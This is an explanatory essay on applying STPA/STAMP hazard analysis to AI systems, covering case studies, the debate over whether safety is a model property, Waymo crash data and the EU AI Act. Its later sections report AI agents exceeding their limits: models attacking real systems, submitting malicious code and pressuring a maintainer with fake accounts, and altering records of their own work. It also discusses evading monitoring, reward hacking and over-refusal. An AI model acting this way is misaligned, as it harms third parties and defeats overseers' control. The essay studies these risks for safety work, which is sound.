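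Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats and adjust the agent. In one loss scenario, they miscalculate the agent's error rate and adjust the agent in the wrong direction. In another, they add a term to its instructions and unexpectedly change how it treats other chats.

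The sampling could fail even if the staff calculated correctly. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 concerns a plot, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes any such conversation is

$$1 - 0.99999^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 percent. The control diagram would show a feedback channel, but the staff would learn almost nothing from it about missed plots. They would do better to test the agent on conversations that are known to concern plots.

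Barrett and colleagues report that many rows of their table applied to this case. That is weak evidence for the table, because the rows are very general and nearly all give the hazard as "System safety constraint X not met". Such prompts can remind an analyst to consider something, but the criticism of the MORT checklist applies to them too.

They acknowledge that they studied only one simple loop, and only while the system is operating, and that they left out groups of interacting AI agents, AI systems that change their own training, and the layers of management and regulation above the controllers. They did not compare their framework with others, do not claim that the list is complete, and leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's.

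### A drone that learned to fly

STPA normally examines commands one at a time. This is difficult when a neural network has learned the whole task by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), because the network has no separate part for, say, avoiding trees. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the mission instead of the controller. They trained a simulated delivery drone on the complete flight, then tested it separately on three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

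They treated "obstacle avoidance" as the control action and listed how it could be unsafe, such as coming too late or not being strong enough. They then flew the drone around a single tree in different winds:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With no wind, a cluster of three trees reduced the drone's success rate to 90 percent. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the drone avoiding obstacles too strongly or too weakly. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training.

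Their results do not support that conclusion. One of their hazards was coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, and the drone did this even in the windless test with a single tree. The success rate was still 100 percent because the drone reached the other side every time. Twenty successes also cannot rule out a serious failure rate, since a drone that fails on 14 percent of flights still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 in a row.

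Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed training the drone in stronger winds and penalising it for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results of this retraining for a later paper, so it is not yet known whether their analysis made the drone safer.

The method also loses part of what makes STPA useful, because it replaces the control structure with phases of flight and so leaves out the person who decides whether to launch in a strong wind. An ordinary series of tests in rising wind would have found the same weakness. STPA's main contribution here was to define flying too close as a hazard, which the success rate did not show.

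### Language models as analysts

STPA involves a lot of repetitive listing, and several groups have given this work to language models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that splits the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates a blank entry for every control action under each of STPA's four headings, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a heading, but it can still leave a controller out of the control structure.

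One study used five language models to analyse the hazards of an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Repeating the analysis with the same model usually gave a similar number, so the choice of model mattered much more than chance. A model that includes more controllers in its diagram of a system automatically has more entries to fill in, so a longer list may not contain more real hazards. Someone would have to check the lists against known flaws, as the organisers of the exercises for the nuclear regulator did with human analysts.

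Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool. The hazards they found included an unrecorded call to the model and a report sent out with errors still in it. Based partly on these hazards, they wrote 29 rules, 21 for how the model should analyse a system and eight for the surrounding software. They then gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding the 21 rules to its instructions raised the share of requests it handled entirely safely from 10 to 80 percent. A general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless made almost no difference.

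Another of Tetteh and colleagues' results did not replicate. In an early trial, a pair of models analysing the tool appeared to rediscover all eight software rules only when given the complete set of instructions. When the team repeated the trial under stricter conditions, the models found six of the eight with no instructions and three with the complete set. Further repetitions suggested that most of the variation was noise. The scoring also matched keywords, so a model got credit for using the right words even if it had not understood the hazard.

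Carlucci and colleagues' 250 scenarios might have been very different if another language model had produced them. Human analysts also disagree with one another, but copies of one model are more likely to miss the same hazards.

### Checking the findings

Few of these studies measured what the analysts had missed. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) did so by running a wargame, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. One team used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for deliberate attacks, to defend an invented system in which one person supervises a swarm of drones with the help of AI. A second team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, planned 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. The defenders' list of hazards also did not include a drone becoming uncontrollable.

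Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but the defenders anticipated slightly fewer than half of them. The real share of missed attacks could be higher, because the attackers used a modified form of the same method and may have overlooked some of the same things. The exercise, with one pair of teams and one invented system, is too small to establish a general miss rate, though it does show that a completed analysis can leave out a great deal.

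In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) recommends that AI developers assign one or two people to apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with the risks their company has already identified. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their findings, because only the companies know how often each problem occurs. They propose that companies publish summaries of their operating data and give an auditor the details in confidence. The necessary data would differ from one finding to another:

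| Possible problem | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The stop command comes too late | Compare the time from alert to intervention with the time before the agent's code goes into use |
| Controls weaken together | Track the number and age of exceptions, the alerts removed, and the amount of code per reviewer |
| Monitoring does not suit a new model | Run the same monitoring tests before and after the change |
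| The agent's explanation influences reviewers | Show the explanation to a random half of reviewers and count the planted errors that each half catches |

Any firm that uses coding agents could carry out the last check without access to an AI company. If reviewers normally catch 80 percent of planted errors and the explanation lowers this to 70 percent, about 290 reviews in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large software team could collect that many in weeks.

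## Whether a general-purpose model can be judged safe before its use is known

The sepsis alarm, the coding agents and the delivery drone each had a known use, so analysts could list the losses that mattered and look for states that might lead to them. A developer that releases a general-purpose model cannot do this, because customers decide later what to use it for. A hazard is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and most of that system does not exist yet when the model is released.

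The use also determines how much risk people will accept. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give a common definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and point out that there is no universal standard for what is acceptable. A model that is wrong once in a thousand answers might be good enough for suggesting recipes but not for calculating drug doses. They also argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened. Safety engineers have mostly applied the word to harm to health, property and the environment, while people who write about AI also use it for systemic injustice, threats to humanity's existence and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Someone who calls a model safe therefore has to specify which harms they mean, as well as the setting.

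### The case against safety as a model property

The best-known statement of the problem is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). It argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningful only if they specify a context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the criminal doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. In STAMP's terms, the model gets no feedback about the dangerous part of the process, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never helping a phisher.

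Some invented numbers show what such refusals would cost. Say a provider receives 1,000,000 requests for emails, and 100 of them are for phishing but look just like the rest. Any rule for refusing requests will then refuse about the same share of both kinds. If the provider refuses 90 percent, the results are

$$0.9 \times 100 = 90 \text{ phishing emails stopped}$$
$$0.9 \times 999{,}900 = 899{,}910 \text{ legitimate emails blocked}$$

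The provider blocks 9,999 legitimate emails for every phishing email it stops, however many requests it refuses. A filter that could partly tell the two kinds apart would do better. But because phishing is so rare, a filter that caught 90 percent of phishing requests and wrongly refused only 1 percent of the others would still block 111 legitimate emails for each phishing email.

The recipient's mail scanner has the information that the model lacks, because it can compare the link with a list of malicious sites. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners have been improving for a couple of decades, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

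A company that hosts a model can also examine an account's whole history, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging one request at a time. Suppose that phishers' requests are twice as likely as other people's to name a bank. One such request only doubles the odds that the account belongs to a phisher, but ten in a row multiply them by 1,024, and twenty by about a million. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, the odds are about 1 to 10 after ten requests and 105 to 1 after twenty. This assumes that the requests are independent evidence, which they often are not. A bank's own marketing staff would name a bank every time, so a person still has to look at the account before closing it.

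Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped. Disinformation does not require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

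They make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because users would lose much less than if all emails were blocked.

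Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that testing the model alone makes sense when the worry is wrong answers. They mention an investigation that found most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers should also change what they expect from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They think people can misuse any model, so they would use red teaming to get early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do. They would also have outsiders lead it, because a developer may not want to find problems it can't fix. If a developer finds that its model gives out dangerous information, it can fix the model and avoid bad press. But if it shows that the model can help run a hacking campaign, it may have no fix, and would then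 have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

### When the model is the right place to act

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. He thought it was unhelpful to rule out either kind across the board, and that choosing between them took skill and careful thought. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and do not say that training models to refuse harmful requests is useless.

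What decides most cases is whether an output is harmful in nearly every setting, or only in settings that the model has no information about. Wybitul (2025) puts most requests in a grey zone between clearly benign and clearly harmful, where the same output can be either, depending on who asked for it and why. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples divide up like this:

| Output | When it does harm | Where a safeguard can work |
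|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Always | In the model |
| Nude image of an adult | When the person has not consented | In the model, but only by refusing all such images |
| Email about a deadline | When the link or attachment is malicious | In mail scanners and the host's account records |
| Accurate news summary | When someone adds a misleading context | On the social network where it appears |
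| School essay | When a student was supposed to write it alone | At the school |

The nude image shows that costs matter too. Let *p* be the probability that a request serves a harmful purpose, *H* the harm that a refusal would then prevent, and *c* the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusing does more good than harm when

$$p \times H > (1 - p) \times c$$

In the email example *p* is 0.0001, so *H* would have to be more than 9,999 times *c*. A single phishing email, which most recipients ignore, probably does not do that much damage. Detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen might do far more, so it could be right to refuse it even if nearly everyone who asked was an honest researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor show that refusing such requests does some harm, but that does not settle whether refusing is justified.

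They would reply that *H* should include only the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or an older model. In 2024 they and a group of colleagues estimated that the openly released models of the time added little risk by finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but added a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. A more capable model can add more risk even in the same setting, so the risk depends on the model and the setting together.

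The task also affects what a model can observe. The phishing example assumes that the model only writes text, but Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine AI carrying out a whole attack. It would search social media for information about the victim, write the email, take over an account, steal data and hide the evidence. An agent that did this would have most of the context that a model writing only the email lacks, so training it to refuse would be much more useful. The attacker might respond by giving each step to a different agent, so that none handled enough of the attack to recognise it. Spera gives a similar example, in which two agents can leak a file only by working together.

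Changing the model also has the advantage of leverage, because one change can reach every product built on it. Suppose that 1,000 products use the same model and each does the same amount of harm. If the companies selling them could each install a perfect safeguard but only 60 percent did so, the harm would fall by 60 percent. A change to the model that prevented 70 percent of the harm in every product would do more, despite being a worse safeguard. Doing both would prevent

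$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.88$$

or 88 percent. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends a combination of this kind, with limits on the training data, on the model itself, and on the inputs, outputs and actions of the finished system, because each type of limit fails in its own way.

A developer can make many products safer by improving the model they all use, but cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded to their own computers. A harmful change can also spread to 1,000 products as easily as a helpful one.

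### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, by McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) of the University of York, divides safety work into upstream and downstream. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose model and what it can do, such as explaining how to make a bomb or evading human control. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person who moves unexpectedly. In a factory, the same robot may mainly need a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

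Upstream work often sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues do not consider this ability a hazard in the engineering sense, because a model might use the extra copies to attack a power grid, look for signs of cancer or draw cats. They compare it to a bursting aircraft engine, which can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers give such an event special attention because it can do damage in so many ways.

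Work done on a model before its use is known can sometimes support a claim that holds in every setting. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, neither can any product that relies on the model alone for such help. AI researchers have proposed this argument, among others, for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues doubt that developers can make a strong case for inability without fully understanding how the model works inside. Testers may fail to bring out an ability that the model has. The argument also becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer dangerous things they cannot do.

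Other upstream results also mean little until the model's use is known. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks have succeeded in tens of percent of tests, while a traditional safety target might be one dangerous failure in a million operations. Whether that gap matters depends on the use. If 20 percent of attempts succeed, a public chatbot that receives 1,000 attempts a day will be jailbroken 200 times a day on average. An internal tool for 50 trusted employees might receive one attempt a year and be jailbroken once every five years.

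#### Analysing a part before anyone knows the car

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, lets suppliers develop and analyse a part without knowing which vehicle will use it. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues consider this similar in concept to testing a general-purpose model.

Safety engineers have found it hard in practice to assess a part before its use is known, even when the part is an electric motor. One engineer advised on a flat motor that could be used in at least four layouts: one on every wheel; one on each front wheel and one on the back axle; one on each back wheel; or just one on the back axle. The effect of a failure depends on the layout. If the only motor cuts out, the car loses power. If one of two rear motors cuts out while the other keeps driving its wheel, the car may also pull to one side. The supplier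 has to analyse every layout a customer might choose, which is more complicated than analysing one actual car.

A supplier can reduce this work by assuming, for example, that the motor will always drive a whole axle, and telling carmakers to check that this is true. A model developer could likewise state that its tests assumed a pharmacist would check any dose before a patient received it. The developer's claim would then apply only to customers who met that condition, and someone would have to check that they did. But while the supplier has only four layouts to consider, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer could not write an assumption for each one, and would not think of some of them.

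McDermid and colleagues suggest a more modest way to connect upstream research with downstream engineering. Researchers would list general ways a model can go wrong, such as performing worse when conditions differ from its training data. Engineers would then work out what each of these could do in their own product. If a self-driving car trained in France will be used in Germany, they would check whether the road signs differ, whether shared signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since smaller signs are harder to detect from far away.

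McDermid and colleagues call this idea speculative. Methods like HAZOP look for deviations from what a system is supposed to do, which is much harder to specify for a general-purpose model. The idea also requires a downstream engineer to receive the list, and there may be none when people use a chatbot directly for whatever comes up.

Engineers often protect a system by having a second component check the first, and a company might use one AI model to check another's answers. If both are versions of the same general-purpose model, or learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes. The second model would then miss the first one's errors, just as a hard frost could disable both the sensor and the relief valve on a storage tank. McDermid and colleagues are therefore especially sceptical of safety cases that rely on one AI system to check another.

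### A mile of driving and its missing equivalent

Driverless taxis show how much easier it is to measure safety when the use is narrow. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its estimate for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77} \approx 0.82$$

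or 82 percent. Waymo calculated the human rate from police and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, and adjusted for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

Even this comparison depends on what people count and where. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, also compared Waymo with human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Its rate for Waymo is nearly twice the company's own rate of injury crashes, so the institute apparently counted a different range of crashes. The two studies also disagree about where Waymo's advantage is greatest:

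| City | Waymo's figures for injury crashes | Institute's figures for crashes |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |

The institute's city figures come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Both studies found that Waymo vehicles had fewer crashes than human drivers in all three cities, but San Francisco ranks first in one study and last in the other.

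A regulator cannot tell from either set of figures how the taxis will behave in a different setting. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its cities get very little snow. In a Fortune report, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) describes two incidents on California's freeways. On 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered a construction zone that was closed to traffic. Separately, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided, but the state barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban is consistent with the record on city streets because the two concern different uses of the same technology.

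Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough to release, and uses the crash statistics afterwards as a check.

A developer that wanted a similar figure for a general-purpose model would need a unit equivalent to the mile. Miles are useful because human drivers also travel them, and because American rules require companies like Waymo to report their crashes. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have about 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but researchers have enough data to adjust for such differences.

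The obvious candidate for a model is the request, but requests differ far more than miles do. Suppose a model causes harm once in a million requests for recipes and once in a thousand requests for drug doses. If 1 percent of its requests are about doses and the rest are about recipes, the average is

$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

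or 11 harmful answers per million. In a hospital product where half the requests are about doses, the same model would give about 500 harmful answers per million, 45 times as many. A developer could report the first figure truthfully and still mislead the hospital.

Counting completed tasks or hours of work would not solve this, since an hour of writing advertisements is very different from an hour of advising patients. Harm is also hard to count. A car's sensors detect most collisions, but a patient may become ill days after a wrong answer, and the developer may never find out. A human benchmark is often missing too, because hardly anyone records how much harm people do per million pieces of advice.

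These problems are easier to handle once the use is fixed. A hospital could count missed cases of sepsis per thousand premature babies, with and without the alarm. A software company could count serious faults per thousand code changes and compare its agents with its engineers. Each rate would describe one use of the model, and the developer could publish them in a table. But to combine them into a single safety rate, the developer would need to know how often customers will use the model for each purpose, and customers have not decided that when the model is released.

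### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that supply AI systems or general-purpose models (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), with separate rules for systems and models. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, for example if it is a safety component of a product.

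This division exists because it is hard to judge a model without knowing its use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk, for the purposes of the Act, as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Nobody can estimate that probability without some idea of how people will use the model, so the Act relies on capability instead.

The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk". *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the Act, defines this as a risk that is specific to highly capable models, has a significant effect on the European market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The last condition reflects the argument from leverage, since a fault in one model can reach every company that builds on it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to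 develop and spreading disinformation on a large scale. The Commission adds that less advanced models can also pose systemic risks because of their reach or their scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around them. Both depend on how people deploy the model, so even the rules for models depend partly on context.

The distinction also matters for models that companies use only internally. The Act's duties for models generally do not apply if a company uses its own model for internal work that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an AI company that runs its most capable model as a coding agent cannot avoid the duties by keeping the model in-house.

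The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into certain products that other EU laws already regulate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The duties that depend on a model's capabilities will therefore have applied for more than two years before most of the duties that depend on a high-risk use begin.

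## When the component learns, is replaced and responds to its overseers

Once a hospital or a software company has decided what to use a model for, analysts can list the hazards and draw the control structure, but they still have to describe the model as a part of that structure. Engineers can check an ordinary part, such as a valve, against a specification, and they know everything it can do. The valve keeps behaving as it did in testing until it wears out, and it cannot detect that it is being tested. Analysts cannot count on any of this with a general-purpose model.

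### The missing specification

Programmers write ordinary software to meet written requirements, and reviewers can check the code against them. But developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. The model has no written specification for each situation, and no one can tell from reading the numbers whether they meet a requirement. Barrett and colleagues observe that the older hazard analyses worked best on systems that did not learn and had stable, explicitly programmed objectives.

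Developers do write general principles. In principles that cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. A reviewer can use such a principle to identify flagrant violations but to settle few borderline cases, so it is often unclear whether a model has failed in the engineer's sense.

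Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show the difficulty. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Judged by those instructions, a model that attacked what it took for a practice target may not have failed. In STAMP's terms, its process model was wrong because the people running the test had given it false information.

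Another incident is harder to excuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a hacking exercise. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

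Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test, which looks like another wrong process model. But Mythos 5 also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Correcting its information would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attacks. The researchers found similar but less marked results in other companies' models.

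### Requisite variety

STPA's third step starts from a list of the controller's commands. The batch reactor's computer had only four, to open or close each of two valves. An agent that writes and runs programs has no comparable list. If it had only 20 basic commands and a task took ten steps, the number of possible sequences would be

$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

or ten trillion. Analysts can group these under headings such as "changes the company's code", but then one heading covers both a repair and a disaster.

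W. Ross Ashby, whose four conditions for control Leveson adopted, proved a result in the 1950s that bears on this problem. He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states or actions that are possible. Suppose that a system can suffer *D* different disturbances and its controller has *R* different responses. Suppose also that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so a single outcome can cover at most *R* disturbances. The number of outcomes *O* that the controller has to put up with is therefore

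$$O \geq \frac{D}{R}$$

Ashby summarized the limit on a controller as "only variety can destroy variety". If a system faces twelve disturbances, even a perfect controller with three responses cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. It needs twelve responses to hold the system to one outcome.

Because of the second supposition, the law still allows people to control an agent with a larger repertoire than their own. A locked door produces the same outcome for every visitor who lacks the key, so one response deals with any number of such visitors. A command that reliably stops an agent works in the same way. This is much of the reason that Leveson's passive controls, such as the door that breaks an electrical circuit when it opens, are effective.

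The difficulty returns when the overseers want the agent to do useful work. Stopping it every time is safe, but then it does no useful work. To stop it only when it is about to do harm, the overseers need a process model detailed enough to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Under Ashby's law, designers must therefore either increase the overseers' variety, for example by having another AI model review the agent's actions, or reduce the agent's variety.

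Anthropic has tried the second option with customers who defend computer systems. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk of misuse is much lower if customers receive only particular outputs, such as a security alert or a patch for a flaw, than if they can steer the model directly. An alert can take a fixed form, but a patch is a program, so its contents can vary widely and somebody still has to test it.

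### A part that changes every ten weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, a long document of test results, is dated 1 September, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. The second version therefore came about twelve weeks after the first, and the third about ten weeks after that. Each version comes in two forms. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved customers. A hazard analysis has to specify both the version and the form it covers.

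The STPA of factory vehicles that Peper studied took about 300 person-hours. One analyst working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks for that, leaving two and a half weeks before the next version arrives. The analyst could keep most of the analysis, because installing a new model does not change the losses, the hazards or the diagram of who controls whom. The tests of the model have to be repeated, along with any step in the analysis that relied on them.

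Outside tests can be out of date by the day a model is released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch. In a later assessment, METR (2026) calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early". Its tests concerned the model's ability to do AI research, and a few more weeks of development may not have changed that ability much. The same may not be true of every behaviour, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

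### People and organisations also learn and conceal

A defender of STAMP can fairly reply that the same is true of people. No job description covers every case, and employees can do an unlimited number of things. They learn, pick up bad habits and leave, and their replacements have to be trained. They also respond to whoever is checking on them, like the staff who hid small incidents from agencies that rewarded low counts. Leveson built STAMP to cover such organisations, so it was already meant to handle parts that respond to their overseers.

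Barrett and colleagues compare AI models to people. They argue that both have very large neural networks that outsiders cannot easily read, and that both may be aware of their situation and deceive others. They add that analysts have applied STPA to cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, by which they mean a chief executive in charge of thousands of people. This comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because staff have their own reasons to obey a chief executive, such as their salaries, the law and their colleagues' opinion of them, and these have no obvious equivalent for a model.

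They also concede that AI may differ from people in kind, citing speed, optimisation pressure and the scale on which deception is possible. They do not develop the list, but it is fairly easy to see how each affects a control loop.

Barrett and colleagues expect two of STPA's four types of unsafe control action to be especially hard to prevent when people oversee a faster AI. These are commands that come too late and commands that last for the wrong length of time. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of coding agents includes an example of the first, a late stop command.

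Optimisation pressure is the intensity of the search for whatever scores well. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 happens on a way to earn a bonus without doing the work. If 100 employees each try something new once a week, they make 5,200 attempts in a year, and the chance that any of them finds it is

$$1 - 0.99999^{5200} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 percent. A training run with 10 million attempts would find it about 100 times. Training would then strengthen the behaviour, because it scored well. A badly chosen measure that an office could live with for years may therefore be dangerous as a training target.

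A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a tendency to mislead overseers would be present in all of them. A dishonest employee, by contrast, can mislead a few colleagues at a time, and most other employees are honest.

Some differences between AI models and human operators help the people in charge, and Barrett and colleagues leave these out. Investigators could not return the crew of the Tupolev to the runway at Moscow and watch them land again with one instruction changed, but AISI did something close to that with Mythos 5. Companies can also keep a record of what their models write and do, which no employer has for its staff. After its first disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and found no further incidents as serious as the four. But an earlier, narrower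 search had missed one of the four, so keeping a complete record did not guarantee that the company would find every incident.

The reply from human organisations fails if an AI is so capable that no arrangement of controllers can constrain it. Barrett and colleagues accept this possibility, but think a control diagram might still help designers see that they could not control the system and so should not build it. That is a reasonable use of the method, but it depends on the analysts recognising that the controls in their diagram would not work, even though the diagram could be complete and look much like any other.

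### Agents that act on their controllers

STAMP's diagrams show commands going down and feedback coming up. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on Leveson's book of the same title, argues that capable AI agents complicate this picture because they can act on any of the controllers above them. Its writer modelled the risk of losing control of AI at AISI in 2024 and now works at the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit.

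The essay counts damage to a controller's ability to sense, understand, decide or act as a hazard, and gives examples at several levels of the hierarchy:

| Level | What an AI might do to it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents in use | Gain access that it should not have, or run where nobody is monitoring |
| Research and development | Sabotage the work, or replace the people who would have noticed a problem |
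| Regulators and courts | Weaken their oversight through lobbying and legal influence |
| The public | Spread propaganda that damages democratic debate |

An agent might do these things because a person told it to, or because training had given it the wrong goals. The essay treats loss of control as a process in which each breach weakens a controller and makes the next breach easier, until nobody can regain control.

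An agent can replace people in research without any bad intention. The essay points out that a smaller staff means fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose ten people know about a dangerous shortcut and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If automation reduces the ten to three, the chance falls to 27 percent. A control structure drawn before the change would look the same afterwards unless the analyst had included whistleblowing as a source of feedback.

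The essay concludes that AI may turn safety into a security problem. The difference is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take a building with ten doors, each of which is unlocked by mistake 1 percent of the time. Someone who wanders up to a door at random gets in 1 percent of the time. A burglar who tries every door gets in with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or nearly 10 percent. The doors are exactly as reliable in both cases. Accident statistics describe the wanderer, so they can make a system look far safer than it is against something that searches for gaps.

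There is some evidence for the lower levels of the table. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure was a controller, because he or she decided which code the project accepted. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own work, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). According to the same report, METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their written reasoning. None of these incidents involved a legislator, a court or a regulator. For those levels, the essay offers an argument about what AI could do in principle. The argument is stronger for AI that people direct, because people already lobby and spread propaganda.

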